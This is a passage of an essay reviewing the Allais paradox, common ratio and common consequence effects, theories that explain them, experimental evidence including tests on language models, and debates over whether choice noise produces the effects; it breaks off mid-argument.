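# Common ratio and common consequence effects as evidence against expected utility theory

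## The two effects and the axiom they violate

The common ratio effect and the common consequence effect are patterns in how people choose between gambles. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk in economics and philosophy, rules out both. The French economist Maurice Allais proposed them as thought experiments in 1953, and they are now the most familiar evidence that people do not maximize expected utility. They also bear on the more general claim that any sufficiently capable agent, human or artificial, must maximize expected utility. Both effects are usually thought to violate the same axiom.

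### Expected utility and its four axioms

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An 80% chance of 4,000 dollars is a lottery whose other 20% falls on nothing, and a sure 3,000 counts as a lottery too. Expected utility theory gives each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

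Utility need not be proportional to money. If each extra thousand adds less utility than the one before, the agent will turn down some gambles that pay more on average than the sure alternative. This is ordinary risk aversion, and it is consistent with expected utility theory.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get the utilities out of preferences. In the modern version of their result, the preferences have to satisfy four axioms, for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

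- **Completeness:** the agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, then mixing each with Z in the same proportion leaves the preference unchanged.
- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

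One can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out this theorem in full. The agent need not calculate anything; its preferences just have to fit some function u. The zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, so we can set u(0) = 0 below without loss of generality.

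Both effects violate the independence axiom. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you receive Z or your choice of X or Y. Your choice matters only if you don't receive Z, so it seems that your opinion of Z should not affect whether you choose X or Y. According to Mongin's *The Allais paradox* (2018), von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 appendix does not state this condition explicitly, and other writers made it explicit over the following years.

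### The two problems

The usual version of the common ratio problem comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*. They asked people to choose once from each pair:

- A, 3,000 for sure, or B, an 80% chance of 4,000
- C, a 25% chance of 3,000, or D, a 20% chance of 4,000

C and D are A and B with the winning probabilities cut to a quarter. In the first pair 80% took the sure sum, and in the second 65% took the riskier lottery, D. In any group that answers both problems with those majorities, at least 45% must have chosen A and then D. With u(0) = 0, those two choices mean:

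A over B: u(3,000) > 0.80 u(4,000)

D over C: 0.20 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000), so 0.80 u(4,000) > u(3,000)

The two lines contradict each other whatever u is. Choosing A requires the ratio of u(3,000) to u(4,000) to be above 0.8, and choosing D requires it to be below 0.8. The diminishing value of money could explain why someone chooses A even though B pays 3,200 on average and A only 3,000, but no utility function that explains this choice can also explain choosing D.

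Allais's own best-known problem is the common consequence problem, here with the sums in dollars:

- A, 1 million for sure, or B′, a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- C, an 11% chance of 1 million, or D, a 10% chance of 5 million

Many people want A and then D. Again with u(0) = 0:

A over B′: u(1M) > 0.10 u(5M) + 0.89 u(1M), so 0.11 u(1M) > 0.10 u(5M)

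D over C: 0.10 u(5M) > 0.11 u(1M)

The common consequence effect does not depend on enormous sums. Kahneman and Tversky also asked people to choose between 2,400 for sure and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice was between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. Mongin reports that 82% took the sure sum in the first choice, 83% took the 2,500 gamble in the second, and 61% did both.

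Researchers have mostly studied the two effects separately, but a single set of lotteries generates both. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes these lotteries using a middle prize M, a high prize H, the probability p of winning H in lottery B, and the common ratio r. In the table, any remaining probability is the chance of winning nothing.

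| Lottery | General form | 3,000/4,000 problem (p = 0.8, r = 0.25) | Allais's problem (p = 10/11, r = 0.11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | M for sure | 3,000 for sure | 1 million for sure |
| B | H with probability p | 4,000 at 80% | 5 million at about 91% |
| B′ | H with probability pr, M with probability 1 − r | 4,000 at 20%, 3,000 at 75% | 5 million at 10%, 1 million at 89% |
| C | M with probability r | 3,000 at 25% | 1 million at 11% |
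| D | H with probability pr | 4,000 at 20% | 5 million at 10% |

A choice between A and B, followed by a choice between C and D, is a common ratio problem. Replacing B with B′ makes it a common consequence problem.

In the table, C is a chance r of playing A and otherwise nothing, D is a chance r of playing B and otherwise nothing, and B′ is a chance r of playing B and otherwise A. Independence therefore requires an agent who prefers A to B to also prefer C to D, which mix A and B with nothing, and A to B′, which mix A and B with A. Comparing B′ directly with A and B gives a third test of the theory, on whether people like mixtures as such. This test matters later in the dispute over noise.

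This argument also tacitly assumes that the agent treats a 25% chance of playing B as equivalent to a 20% chance of 4,000. Somebody who treated them differently could choose A and D and still satisfy independence. Mongin points out that the experiments alone cannot show whether this assumption or independence has failed. Most decision theorists blame independence, partly because doing so makes it easier to build alternative theories.

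### What Allais concluded

Allais thought that people who choose A and then D may be perfectly reasonable. He developed the argument around the time of a 1952 conference in Paris, where he faced expected utility theory's leading American defenders, Leonard Savage and Paul Samuelson. By Mongin's account, hardly anyone there defended the theory as a description of actual behaviour, and Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" for that purpose. They disagreed about what Allais called the rational man. Outside the formal sessions, Allais put one or more choice problems to Savage, who promptly gave answers that violated his own theory.

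Allais defined rationality by much weaker conditions than the four axioms. A rational person orders the options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and never prefers a lottery that gives a lower chance of reaching every level of prize. These conditions do not imply independence. Allais gave two reasons for the choices that independence forbids. First, a very prudent person may value the certainty of a large sum for its own sake, but sensibly go for the bigger prize when no option is certain. Second, he argued that the chances within a lottery complement one another, so a person cannot weigh them separately. In B′, the 1% chance of winning nothing is the only risk against a 99% chance of becoming rich, whereas in the second pair the same 1% only raises the chance of winning nothing from 89% to 90%.

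Mongin holds that these reasons, by themselves, show that a person who chooses A and D is not irrational for doing so, but not that a rational person has to choose that way. That seems right, because an agent may have or lack a taste for certainty, much as it may have or lack a taste for money.

Researchers came to read the paradox as an empirical refutation only later. Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952 but published only selected results, in 1979. Rigorous experiments accumulated through the 1960s and 1970s, and Mongin dates the purely empirical reading to Kahneman and Tversky's paper.

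### Changing the formula

One way to accommodate the pattern is to give up independence and replace the expected utility formula. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, does this with probability weighting: a function w turns each stated probability into a decision weight, and the weights are not proportional to the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used the form

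w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and estimated a median γ of 0.61 for gains, along with a value function v(x) = x^0.88. The resulting curve is steep near 0 and near 1 and shallow in between. Going from a 99% chance to certainty therefore counts for much more than going from 10% to 11%.

In the 3,000/4,000 problem everything turns on the value ratio v(3,000)/v(4,000), which is 0.75^0.88, or about 0.78. Choosing A over B requires this ratio to exceed w(0.80)/w(1), and choosing D over C requires it to fall below w(0.20)/w(0.25). Under expected utility both thresholds equal 0.8 and no ratio fits between them. The weighting function pulls them apart:

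w(0.80)/w(1) ≈ 0.61/1 = 0.61

w(0.20)/w(0.25) ≈ 0.26/0.29 ≈ 0.90

Since 0.78 lies between 0.61 and 0.90, the preference reverses. People prefer the sure 3,000 in the first pair because an 80% chance gets a weight of only 0.61. In the second pair, the weights for 20% and 25% are so close that they prefer the larger prize.

The same parameters predict choices less well when the prizes are Allais's millions. For a lottery with several prizes, the 1992 theory weights the chance of getting at least a given prize, so the 1 million in B′ receives the weight w(0.99) − w(0.10). A switch from A to D then requires v(5M)/v(1M) to be between about 1.05 and 1.47. With the exponent 0.88 the ratio is about 4.1, so the theory predicts the riskier lottery in both choices. In the 2,400/2,500 version, the ratio must be between about 1.02 and 1.26. It is 1.04, so the theory correctly predicts the switch.

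This counts only slightly against the theory. Tversky and Kahneman fitted their parameters to data from 25 graduate students and prizes of at most 400 dollars, and they considered the weighting curve reliable only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. Probability weighting can produce both effects, but whether it does in a given problem also depends on the prizes. Producing the switch with prizes in the millions requires a value function that is far flatter at that scale.

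Prospect theory describes how people choose without claiming that they ought to choose that way. Others have changed the expected utility formula to give an account of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Lara Buchak's version, in which a risk function expresses how far the agent will trade chances of something good against risks of something bad. Zero dollars has the same value in every lottery, but how much it lowers a lottery's overall value depends on what else the lottery could pay. Allais's complementarity argument rested on much the same idea.

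### Changing the outcomes

The other way is to keep the axioms and redescribe the outcomes. Imagine Allais's problem as a draw from 100 numbered balls. For someone who chose the riskier lottery, balls 1 to 10 pay 5 million and ball 11 pays nothing. Balls 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery the person chose. Someone who picked B′ and draws ball 11 has given up a certain million and will regret it, whereas someone who picked D and draws ball 11 would probably have won nothing anyway. On this view, "nothing, with regret" and plain "nothing" are different outcomes, so independence no longer links the two choices, and choosing A and then D violates no axiom.

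Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give this idea a formal basis. Their utility function takes in the outcome of the chosen option and also the outcomes the other options would have produced. Preferences over these fuller descriptions satisfy all four axioms, even where the same preferences, read as preferences over money alone, do not. For the 3,000/4,000 problem they use a regret term from earlier work by David Bell. If the agent ends up with y and the other option would have paid z, the utility is

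y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z))

If the two lotteries in each pair are statistically independent and λ is at least 0.003, this function leads to choosing A in the first pair and D in the second, because regret grows very steeply with the sum missed. At λ = 0.003, missing out on 3,000 lowers utility by about 8,100 units and missing out on 4,000 lowers it by about 163,000, where a dollar in hand is worth one unit. In the first pair, B carries a 20% risk of having missed a sure 3,000, which is enough to make A the better choice. In the second pair, C carries a 15% risk of ending with nothing when D would have paid 4,000, which is far worse than any risk that comes with D. The example proves that such a function can produce the pattern, but only by assuming that people feel a great deal of regret.

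There is also direct evidence against regret as the explanation. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a common consequence problem in which both options depended on the same event, the next day's move in the Dow Jones index. Regret then compares what the two options would pay for the same move in the index. A manager who gambles and loses has missed the same 25,000 dollars in both versions of the problem, so regret cannot explain caution in one and gambling in the other. Yet 53% made the pair of choices that expected utility theory forbids. The draw of 100 balls has the same structure, since on ball 11 the person holding D and the person holding B′ have both missed a million. To defend the redescription, one has to say that the loss feels different when it was likely all along, which may be true but is no longer a comparison with what the other choice would have paid.

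The larger problem with redescription is that if a theorist may split "nothing" into as many outcomes as the choices require, every pattern of choice satisfies the axioms and the theory rules none out. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, trace this complaint back to the 1960s and 1970s, when Howard Raiffa objected that zero was no longer the same as zero and Amos Tversky objected that the theory becomes empty both as a description of choice and as a standard for it. Philosophers have responded with rules for when two outcomes count as different. John Broome's rule allows the distinction only where it is rational to prefer one outcome to the other. Another rule, drawn from James Dreier's work, allows it only where the agent actually has such a preference.

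Baccelli and Mongin find these rules too weak to help. A theorist can always think up a respectable reason that the agent never had, and asking the agent is unlikely to settle it, because few people distinguish between outcomes of zero in this way until someone suggests it. They also find the regret explanation incomplete. Someone who takes the sure million and then draws one of balls 1 to 10 has missed 5 million, and should regret that too. When they develop regret into a full theory, they find that it can preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. Koch and colleagues avoid this dilemma by moving the axioms to a different domain, so Allais's choices still violate independence over lotteries with money prizes, the domain in which he posed his problem.

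## Who shows the effects, and under what conditions

Most experiments on the two effects use a paired choice task, in which each participant chooses once from each pair of lotteries. Some people switch in the opposite direction from the one Allais had in mind, choosing the riskier lottery in the first pair and the safer one in the second. Economists call this the reverse effect, and it also violates expected utility theory. Any large group contains some people who switch each way, so experimenters usually report an effect only if one switch clearly outnumbers the other.

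### How often the effects appear

By that standard, both effects are less dependable than their fame suggests. Three economists counted the patterns again from the raw data of the published experiments. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) covered 81 common consequence experiments from 29 studies. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) covered 143 common ratio designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of choices.

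| Result | Common consequence | Common ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A then D significantly more common | 38 (47%) | 85 (59%) |
| No significant difference | 27 (33%) | 43 (30%) |
| Reverse effect significantly more common | 16 (20%) | 15 (10%) |

Blavatskyy and colleagues call the Allais paradox fragile because an experimenter can make it appear, vanish or reverse by choosing the prizes, probabilities and wording. They also regard Allais's example as a stress test, with sums no laboratory can pay and differences in probability people rarely encounter.

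This is a good argument against treating one famous problem as typical of human choice, but it does little to defend expected utility theory, which also rules out the reverse effect. If we add the first and last rows, 54 of the 81 common consequence experiments and 100 of the 143 common ratio designs showed a systematic departure in one direction or the other. The counts also give each design equal weight, whether it had ten participants or several hundred, and some of the null results come from very small groups. The original effect is easy to find with a large sample and a standard question. *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, a Japanese twin study with 1,199 respondents, found that 49% chose A and then D, while only 6% made the reverse switch.

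A single study can find both the common ratio effect and the reverse of the common consequence effect. In an experiment by Baillon and colleagues (2016), which is in both data sets, 36% to 46% of participants showed the common ratio effect, depending on the problem, and at most 10% showed its reverse. On the common consequence problems, 39% to 56% showed the reverse effect and at most 6% showed the original effect. The two sets of problems used different probabilities, and much of the later dispute over noise is about how sensitive the effects are to p and r.

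Independence may not be the axiom people violate most. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, tested all the axioms together for each person separately. For the vast majority, departures from independence were small compared with departures from more basic requirements, such as ordering options consistently and preferring better chances of better prizes.

### Prizes, payment and presentation

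Blavatskyy and colleagues fitted regressions to the individual choices to find out which features of a design matter. The table gives their estimates as changes in the percentage of people who choose A and then D. I converted only the scale of the prizes, which the regressions measure in logarithms. The common consequence figures come from the accepted manuscript, which used 83 experiments.

| Change in design | Common consequence | Common ratio |
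|---|---|---|
| One distribution instead of stages or frequencies | +13.5 points | +21.2 points |
| Middle prize closer to the highest (ratio up by 0.1) | +2.2 | +1.5 |
| Hypothetical prizes ten times larger | +4.4 | +2.5 |
| Real prizes ten times larger | +10.6 | −12.4 |

The common ratio figure in the last row is the only estimate in the table that loses statistical significance once the regression allows for similarities between related experiments, so the row's apparent contradiction may not be real. Real prizes also cover a narrow range, because every study with prizes in the millions used hypothetical money. The pooled data therefore cannot cleanly separate the effect of real payment from the effect of smaller prizes.

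Huck and Müller (2012), a study included in the same data, separates the effect of prize size from that of real payment. It gave Allais's problem to a representative sample of the Dutch population in three versions. With a hypothetical top prize worth about 5.7 million dollars, 34% chose A and then D. With a top prize of about 28 dollars, 15% did so when the money was hypothetical and 19% when it was real. Among students in the laboratory, the three figures were 29%, 5% and 7%. The pattern was therefore much less common with the small prize, and whether that prize was actually paid made little difference.

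That result adds to the difficulty the standard form of prospect theory has with prizes in the millions. Under its value function, only the ratio between the prizes affects the predicted choices. Huck and Müller kept the middle prize at a fifth of the highest throughout, so the theory predicts no difference between the large and small versions.

How the lotteries are presented matters at least as much. Conlisk (1989) used the usual prizes in the millions and presented the lotteries in two formats. When each lottery appeared as a single list of prizes and chances, 44% of 236 people chose A and then D, and 7% made the reverse switch. When the lotteries unfolded in three steps, 11% of 212 people chose A and then D, and 17% made the reverse switch. Leland and colleagues (2019) also compared two formats, but for the common ratio effect and with a top prize of 40 dollars. In the plain format, 54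 of 137 people chose A and then D, while only 11 did in a format designed to make the comparison transparent.

Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that stages and frequencies make the problem easier, so people make fewer mistakes. Another possible explanation is that independence holds in the ordinary format, but the tacit assumption Mongin pointed out fails. That assumption is that people treat a chance of playing B as equivalent to the single lottery it amounts to. When the second pair is presented in stages, it looks like a chance of playing the first, and most people choose as independence requires. Under either explanation, the choices depend on a difference in description that expected utility theory ignores.

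### Splitting an outcome

A smaller change in the description can have the same effect. An 11% chance of a prize can also be listed as a 10% chance and a separate 1% chance of the same prize. Researchers call this event splitting. Several earlier studies had found that splitting reduces the common consequence effect, but that could be because the usual split puts "89% chance of nothing" on its own line in both C and D, which makes it easy to see that the two lotteries share it.

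Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, tested this explanation with 174 students and a middle prize of 25,000 dollars. In her valuation task, a computer adjusted the top prize until the student found the two lotteries equally good. A student who demands a higher top prize to give up A than to give up C shows the common consequence effect. This method can detect a change in caution too small to alter a single choice.

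Each student saw three displays. In the ordinary one, the average student demanded about 14,900 dollars more in the first pair than in the second. The standard split, which put the shared 89% on its own line, cut the difference to about 2,500 dollars. An odd split divided C's winning chance into 5% and 6% and D's losing chance into two 45% chances, so that no line in one matched a line in the other, and the difference became about −2,400 dollars. Neither split left a difference significantly different from zero, so splitting removed the average effect even when it hid what the lotteries had in common.

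The splits did not turn the students into expected utility maximizers, however. In the ordinary display, 44% gave answers consistent with the theory. The standard split raised this to 49%, and the odd split lowered it to 35%. The share showing the reverse effect rose from 12% in the ordinary display to 22% with the standard split and 38% with the odd split. The average effect disappeared largely because violations in opposite directions cancelled out.

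The result counts against the 1992 version of prospect theory, which Weber calls cumulative. That version weights the total chance of getting at least a given prize, and splitting leaves that total unchanged. The original 1979 version can explain the result if people weight each line separately. With the weighting curve from the first section, a 10% chance and a 1% chance get weights of about 0.19 and 0.06, or 0.24 together, while a single 11% chance gets only about 0.20. Splitting therefore makes C more attractive and leaves D's winning chance unchanged. A rival theory by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, in which bad outcomes take weight from good ones, makes a similar prediction. Birnbaum also found that splitting only C removed the effect and splitting only D did not, although splitting D makes the shared part most visible.

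Weber raises the simpler possibility that people faced with long lists just count the winning and losing lines without weighing probabilities. Splitting would then override whatever normally produces the effect and reveal nothing about it. Her experiment cannot rule this out, so it weakens the cumulative theory without refuting it.

Part of the preference for A may also have little to do with probability weighting. Stecher and two co-authors (2020) argue that people dislike the prospect of receiving nothing. In the standard problems, A is the only certain option and the only one that cannot pay zero, so either this dislike or a taste for certainty would lead people to choose it. Their experiments supported the dislike of receiving nothing and found weak or no evidence for the taste for certainty.

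### Expertise and second thoughts

If the effects were simple mistakes, people who deal with risk for a living should make fewer of them. List and Haigh (2005) compared students with professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. *Rethinking Economic Measurement Using Statistical Ensembles* describes the two choices they faced. The first was between $7 for sure and a gamble with a 75% chance of $7, a 20% chance of $10 and a 5% chance of nothing. The second was between a 25% chance of $7 and a 20% chance of $10.

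Of the 30 students, 43% chose A and then D and 10% made the reverse switch, according to the figures that Blavatskyy and colleagues compiled. Of the 54 traders, 13% chose A and then D and 17% made the reverse switch. The traders did not show the students' systematic tilt toward A and then D, though 30% of them still violated the theory.

Trading experience is one possible reason, and the size of the stakes is another. In both pairs the riskier lottery pays 25 cents more on average, and someone to whom 7 dollars is trivial may choose the lottery with the higher average both times. Members of parliament, who have no particular training in gambles, also differed from students when Linde and Vis (2017) gave both groups a common ratio problem with prizes of up to 40 euros. Of the 46 politicians, 10 chose A and then D, and 6 did the reverse. Of the 102 students, who were paid in the same way, 37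 chose A and then D, and 8 did the reverse.

Another test is whether people stand by their choices after thinking about them. The best-known case is Savage, who admitted in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that he had initially chosen A and D in a version with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. He then rewrote the lotteries as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, much like the draw of balls described earlier. For the 11 tickets on which his choice mattered, both problems offered the same choice between $500,000 for sure and a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the sure sum, so he kept A, changed D to C, and concluded that he had corrected an error.

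Savage's table of tickets is also a split display of the kind Weber later tested. Her odd split also changed people's answers, though it gave them no reason to change. So when someone changes their answer after seeing such a table, it is weak evidence that they have understood and accepted the axiom.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and Tversky (1974) had students make their choices, read an argument against the position they had taken, and then choose again. Most kept their original answers, and the arguments produced no overall shift towards the axiom.

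Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used a different method and found more support for independence. Participants first selected, with money at stake, the general rules they wanted their decisions to follow, and many included independence. They then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had selected, they could change the choices, give up the rule or leave the conflict alone. Those who revised something changed their choices more often than they gave up the rule.

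The order of the steps may account for much of the difference. An abstract rule sounds reasonable before people see what they must give up to follow it, and once they have endorsed it, they have a reason to follow it. Slovic and Tversky's students committed themselves to a choice before they heard the argument for the other side. Together, the two studies suggest that some violations are mistakes by people's own standards, while others persist even after people have heard a fair case against them.

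### Language models

Researchers have begun to give similar gambles to large language models, but few of these experiments test the independence axiom directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that "independence of irrelevant alternatives" was the weakest of the six axioms it measured. Despite the similar name, this is a different axiom. It concerns whether adding a third option changes how an agent compares the first two, and an agent can violate it without showing either of Allais's effects.

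The closest test in language models is *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), which checked several model families against all four axioms of expected utility theory. To test independence, it compared a model's choice between two lotteries with its choice after both were mixed with a third lottery. Models that reason in writing before answering complied with the axioms more than models that answer immediately, across model families and sizes.

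The independence questions were easy, though. In the sample item, one option pays 30 dollars with a 67% chance, the other pays 20 dollars with the same chance, and both otherwise pay 10. The first is never worse, so it is the better choice under both prospect theory and expected utility theory. The prompt also included an instruction to maximize monetary gain. An agent that follows this instruction and can do the arithmetic will satisfy independence, whatever it would otherwise have preferred.

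Other experiments test the axiom indirectly. Anyone who maximizes average winnings satisfies independence, and would choose B and D in the 3,000/4,000 problem. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models' choices between gambles with those of such a maximizer. For the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was between 0.86 and 1. It was below 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for 360 human participants. Comparisons between open models with and without training in mathematical reasoning suggested that this training accounted for much of the difference between the two groups of models.

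*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) contains a similar contrast. GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99% of trials when it paid more on average than the sure sum, and in 3% when it paid less. The older GPT-4o-mini took it in 83% and 54% of trials, respectively. A low score on such a test is hard to interpret, because a model could fail to choose the higher average payoff either because it is consistently risk-averse, which the independence axiom allows, or because its choices are inconsistent.

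The results also depend on how the question is asked. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, yet *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found that it priced simple gambles almost exactly at their average value. It valued a 5% chance of 100 dollars at 5 dollars and a 95% chance at 95, where the median person in Tversky and Kahneman's data said 14 and 78. Tversky and Kahneman fitted their probability weighting curve to those human answers, and GPT-4o's answers show no such curve.

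In a betting task, however, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) estimated more probability distortion in every model tested than in people. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found no systematic difference between reasoning models and others in how much a scenario's wording affected them. Neither experiment used linked pairs of lotteries, but they suggest that reasoning models may have the largest advantage when the problem reduces to a calculation.

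In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and fitted a utility to each outcome. They then compared the utility of a lottery with the average utility of its outcomes. The gap was smaller in larger models, as expected utility theory would predict for more coherent agents. But the average gap can be small even when the gap is large for some lotteries, and people violate independence mostly when one option is certain.

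*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave Allais's own problem to models imitating individual human participants. Expected utility theory requires the same share of answers for A as for C. If the options follow the usual lettering, the gap between the two shares was 90 percentage points for one version of DeepSeek V3, 58 for V3.1 and 36 for V4-Flash. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 21 points in the reverse direction. These results come from poor imitations of people, because the correlation between the models' answers to the problem and the real participants' answers was below 0.1 for every model.

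It is hard to infer a language model's preferences from its answers to questions about money. A person who answers a hypothetical question at least knows what money is worth to them. When Tak and colleagues asked a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between $20 and $30, it wrote that an AI cannot receive money and that it should answer "Indifferent", then answered $30. Models stopped gambling entirely when a prompt asked them to act mildly afraid. The classic problems also appear widely in the training data, so Ge and colleagues wrote new ones.

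Such prompts can show whether a model calculates correctly and whether its advice about gambles stays consistent when the wording changes. Testing the model's own preferences would require linked pairs of lotteries over outcomes it pursues without being told to, in tasks where its choice determines what happens next.

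## Whether the effects reveal preferences or noise

People do not always make the same choice when they face the same pair of lotteries again, and economists call this inconsistency choice noise. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues gave 115 students in Zurich each pair eleven times, and every student chose inconsistently on at least one pair. In a paired choice task, people choose between A and B and then between C and D. Someone who chose A and D may have preferred both, or may have preferred A and C and chosen D by mistake.

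Slips would do little harm if they were equally common in both pairs, but there is reason to expect more of them in the second.

### How noise can imitate a common ratio effect

Take an expected utility maximizer who prefers A to B but chooses with logistic noise. In this standard model, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

where g, the logit gap, is the difference in expected utility between the two lotteries, measured in units of noise. With a gap of 1.39, this person chooses A 80% of the time. C and D have the same prizes with the winning probabilities multiplied by r, so the gap between them is r × g. If r is 0.25, the gap shrinks to 0.35 and the person chooses C only 59% of the time. If the slips in the two choices are independent, they choose A then D 33% of the time and B then C only 12% of the time. A group of such people would show a strong common ratio effect,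 although none of them has preferences that violate independence.

For someone who prefers B, the same noise produces the reverse effect. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which lottery the experimenter has made more attractive. In the classic 3,000/4,000 problem, most people choose A.

The argument does not apply to the common consequence effect. The difference in expected utility between A and B′ equals the difference between C and D, since both are r times the difference between A and B, so this kind of noise would affect both choices equally.

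Even for the common ratio effect, the argument depends on the kind of noise. The logistic model adds an error to the value of each lottery as a whole. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that a person who chose this way would sometimes take a 20% chance of a prize over a 25% chance of the same prize. They prefer a model in which the person's utility function varies from moment to moment. In that model, cutting the winning probabilities to a quarter shrinks the error and the gap in expected utility by the same factor, so the person chooses A exactly as often as C. If noise works this way, any reliable difference between the shares choosing A and C counts against expected utility theory.

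The data do not fully support either model. In their 2026 experiment, McGranaghan and colleagues found that noise affected the choice between C and D more than the choice between A and B, as the noise argument requires. But noise also affected the choice between A and B′ more than the choice between C and D, while the simplest additive model predicts that it affects these two choices equally.

### Asking for amounts instead of choices

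McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to get around the problem with paired valuations. A participant might first state the sure sum that is as good as an 80% chance of 30 dollars, and later the sum that would make a 20% chance of winning it as good as a 16% chance of 30 dollars. Expected utility theory requires the same answer both times. Noise affects these answers too, perhaps the second more than the first, but errors that average zero cancel out across a large group. In a choice task, extra noise instead pulls the share of people choosing each option towards 50%.

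The experiment had 900 online participants and 15 combinations of p and r. Participants stated the middle prize in one version of each combination and the high prize in the other. The study found no systematic common ratio preference. According to the counts in McGranaghan and colleagues' online appendix, the preference was significantly more common than its reverse in 5 of the 30 comparisons and significantly less common in 11, and the other 14 showed no significant difference.

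People showed no general tendency toward the common ratio preference across the whole range of p and r, but they showed a clear one near the problem that made the effect famous. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.2, close to the values in that problem, 58% of people who stated the high prize showed the common ratio preference and 27% showed its reverse. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.4, the figures were 27% and 53%. Individuals also varied a great deal at every combination.

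The results counted more strongly against prospect theory than against the effect itself. McGranaghan and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the amounts people stated in the first pair and used it to predict how much more they would state in the second. The theory predicted about 3 to 9 dollars more at every combination, but the actual averages ranged from 2 dollars less to 1 dollar more.

The same participants also made ordinary paired choices, where the effect depended heavily on the size of the sure sum. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.2, the reverse effect was slightly more frequent when the sure sum was 8 dollars, but the common ratio effect was more frequent by 24 percentage points when it was 20 dollars. Noise would produce this pattern, because a larger sure sum makes A more attractive. If people instead had fixed preferences that differed from person to person, then under fairly mild assumptions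 the effect would be equally common at equal distances above and below the sum at which people are indifferent. The data do not show that symmetry.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that the valuation test is itself biased. Errors that average zero in utility do not average zero in dollars if the person is risk-averse. For example, someone whose utility is the square root of money would, without noise, value an 80% chance of 30 dollars at 19.20 dollars. Suppose an error raises or lowers the utility of the gamble by 0.25, with equal probability. Their average answer in the first pair becomes 19.26 dollars. If r is 0.25, the same error counts four times as much in the second pair, and the average answer there is 20.20 dollars. This expected utility maximizer would seem to have a common ratio preference worth almost a dollar. By varying the utility function and the amount of noise in each pair,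 Echenique and Tserenjigmid can produce any two averages.

This is a flaw in the test, but in the standard case it makes the common ratio preference easier to find, as McGranaghan and colleagues had already acknowledged, so it doesn't explain why they didn't find one. The noise in stated amounts could hide a real preference only if it were larger in the first pair.

McGranaghan and colleagues also used a second test, which counts how many people gave a higher answer to one question in a pair than to the other, ignoring the size of the difference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that this test can also fail if a person's two errors are related in certain ways, for example if the second answer is usually slightly too high and occasionally far too low. They do not establish whether people's errors follow such patterns.

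### Counting majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose returning to choices but using a stricter test. Their strong test rejects expected utility theory only if majorities choose A and D, or if majorities choose B and C. Under expected utility theory, someone who prefers A and chooses with logistic noise will choose both A and C more than half the time, however small the difference in expected utility between the options. Noise can therefore shrink this person's majority but not reverse it, and the same holds under many other models of noise. Kahneman and Tversky presented their original result as a reversal of majorities.

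By this test, 41% of the 143 earlier common ratio designs show the effect and 7% show the reverse. In the 2024 data, both figures are 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute much of the difference to the choice of parameters. They simulated a typical prospect theory agent's choices for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The agent switched from A to D in only 383 of them, because one lottery was usually much better than the other. Prospect theory would therefore also predict a low rate. But the agent never made the reverse switch, so the simulation does not explain why the reverse effect was as common as the effect itself in the 2024 data.

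The strong test has a more serious weakness when it is applied to groups, since a group can contain people with opposite preferences. Suppose everyone maximizes expected utility with logistic noise and r is 0.25. Most people mildly favour A, and a minority strongly favours B:

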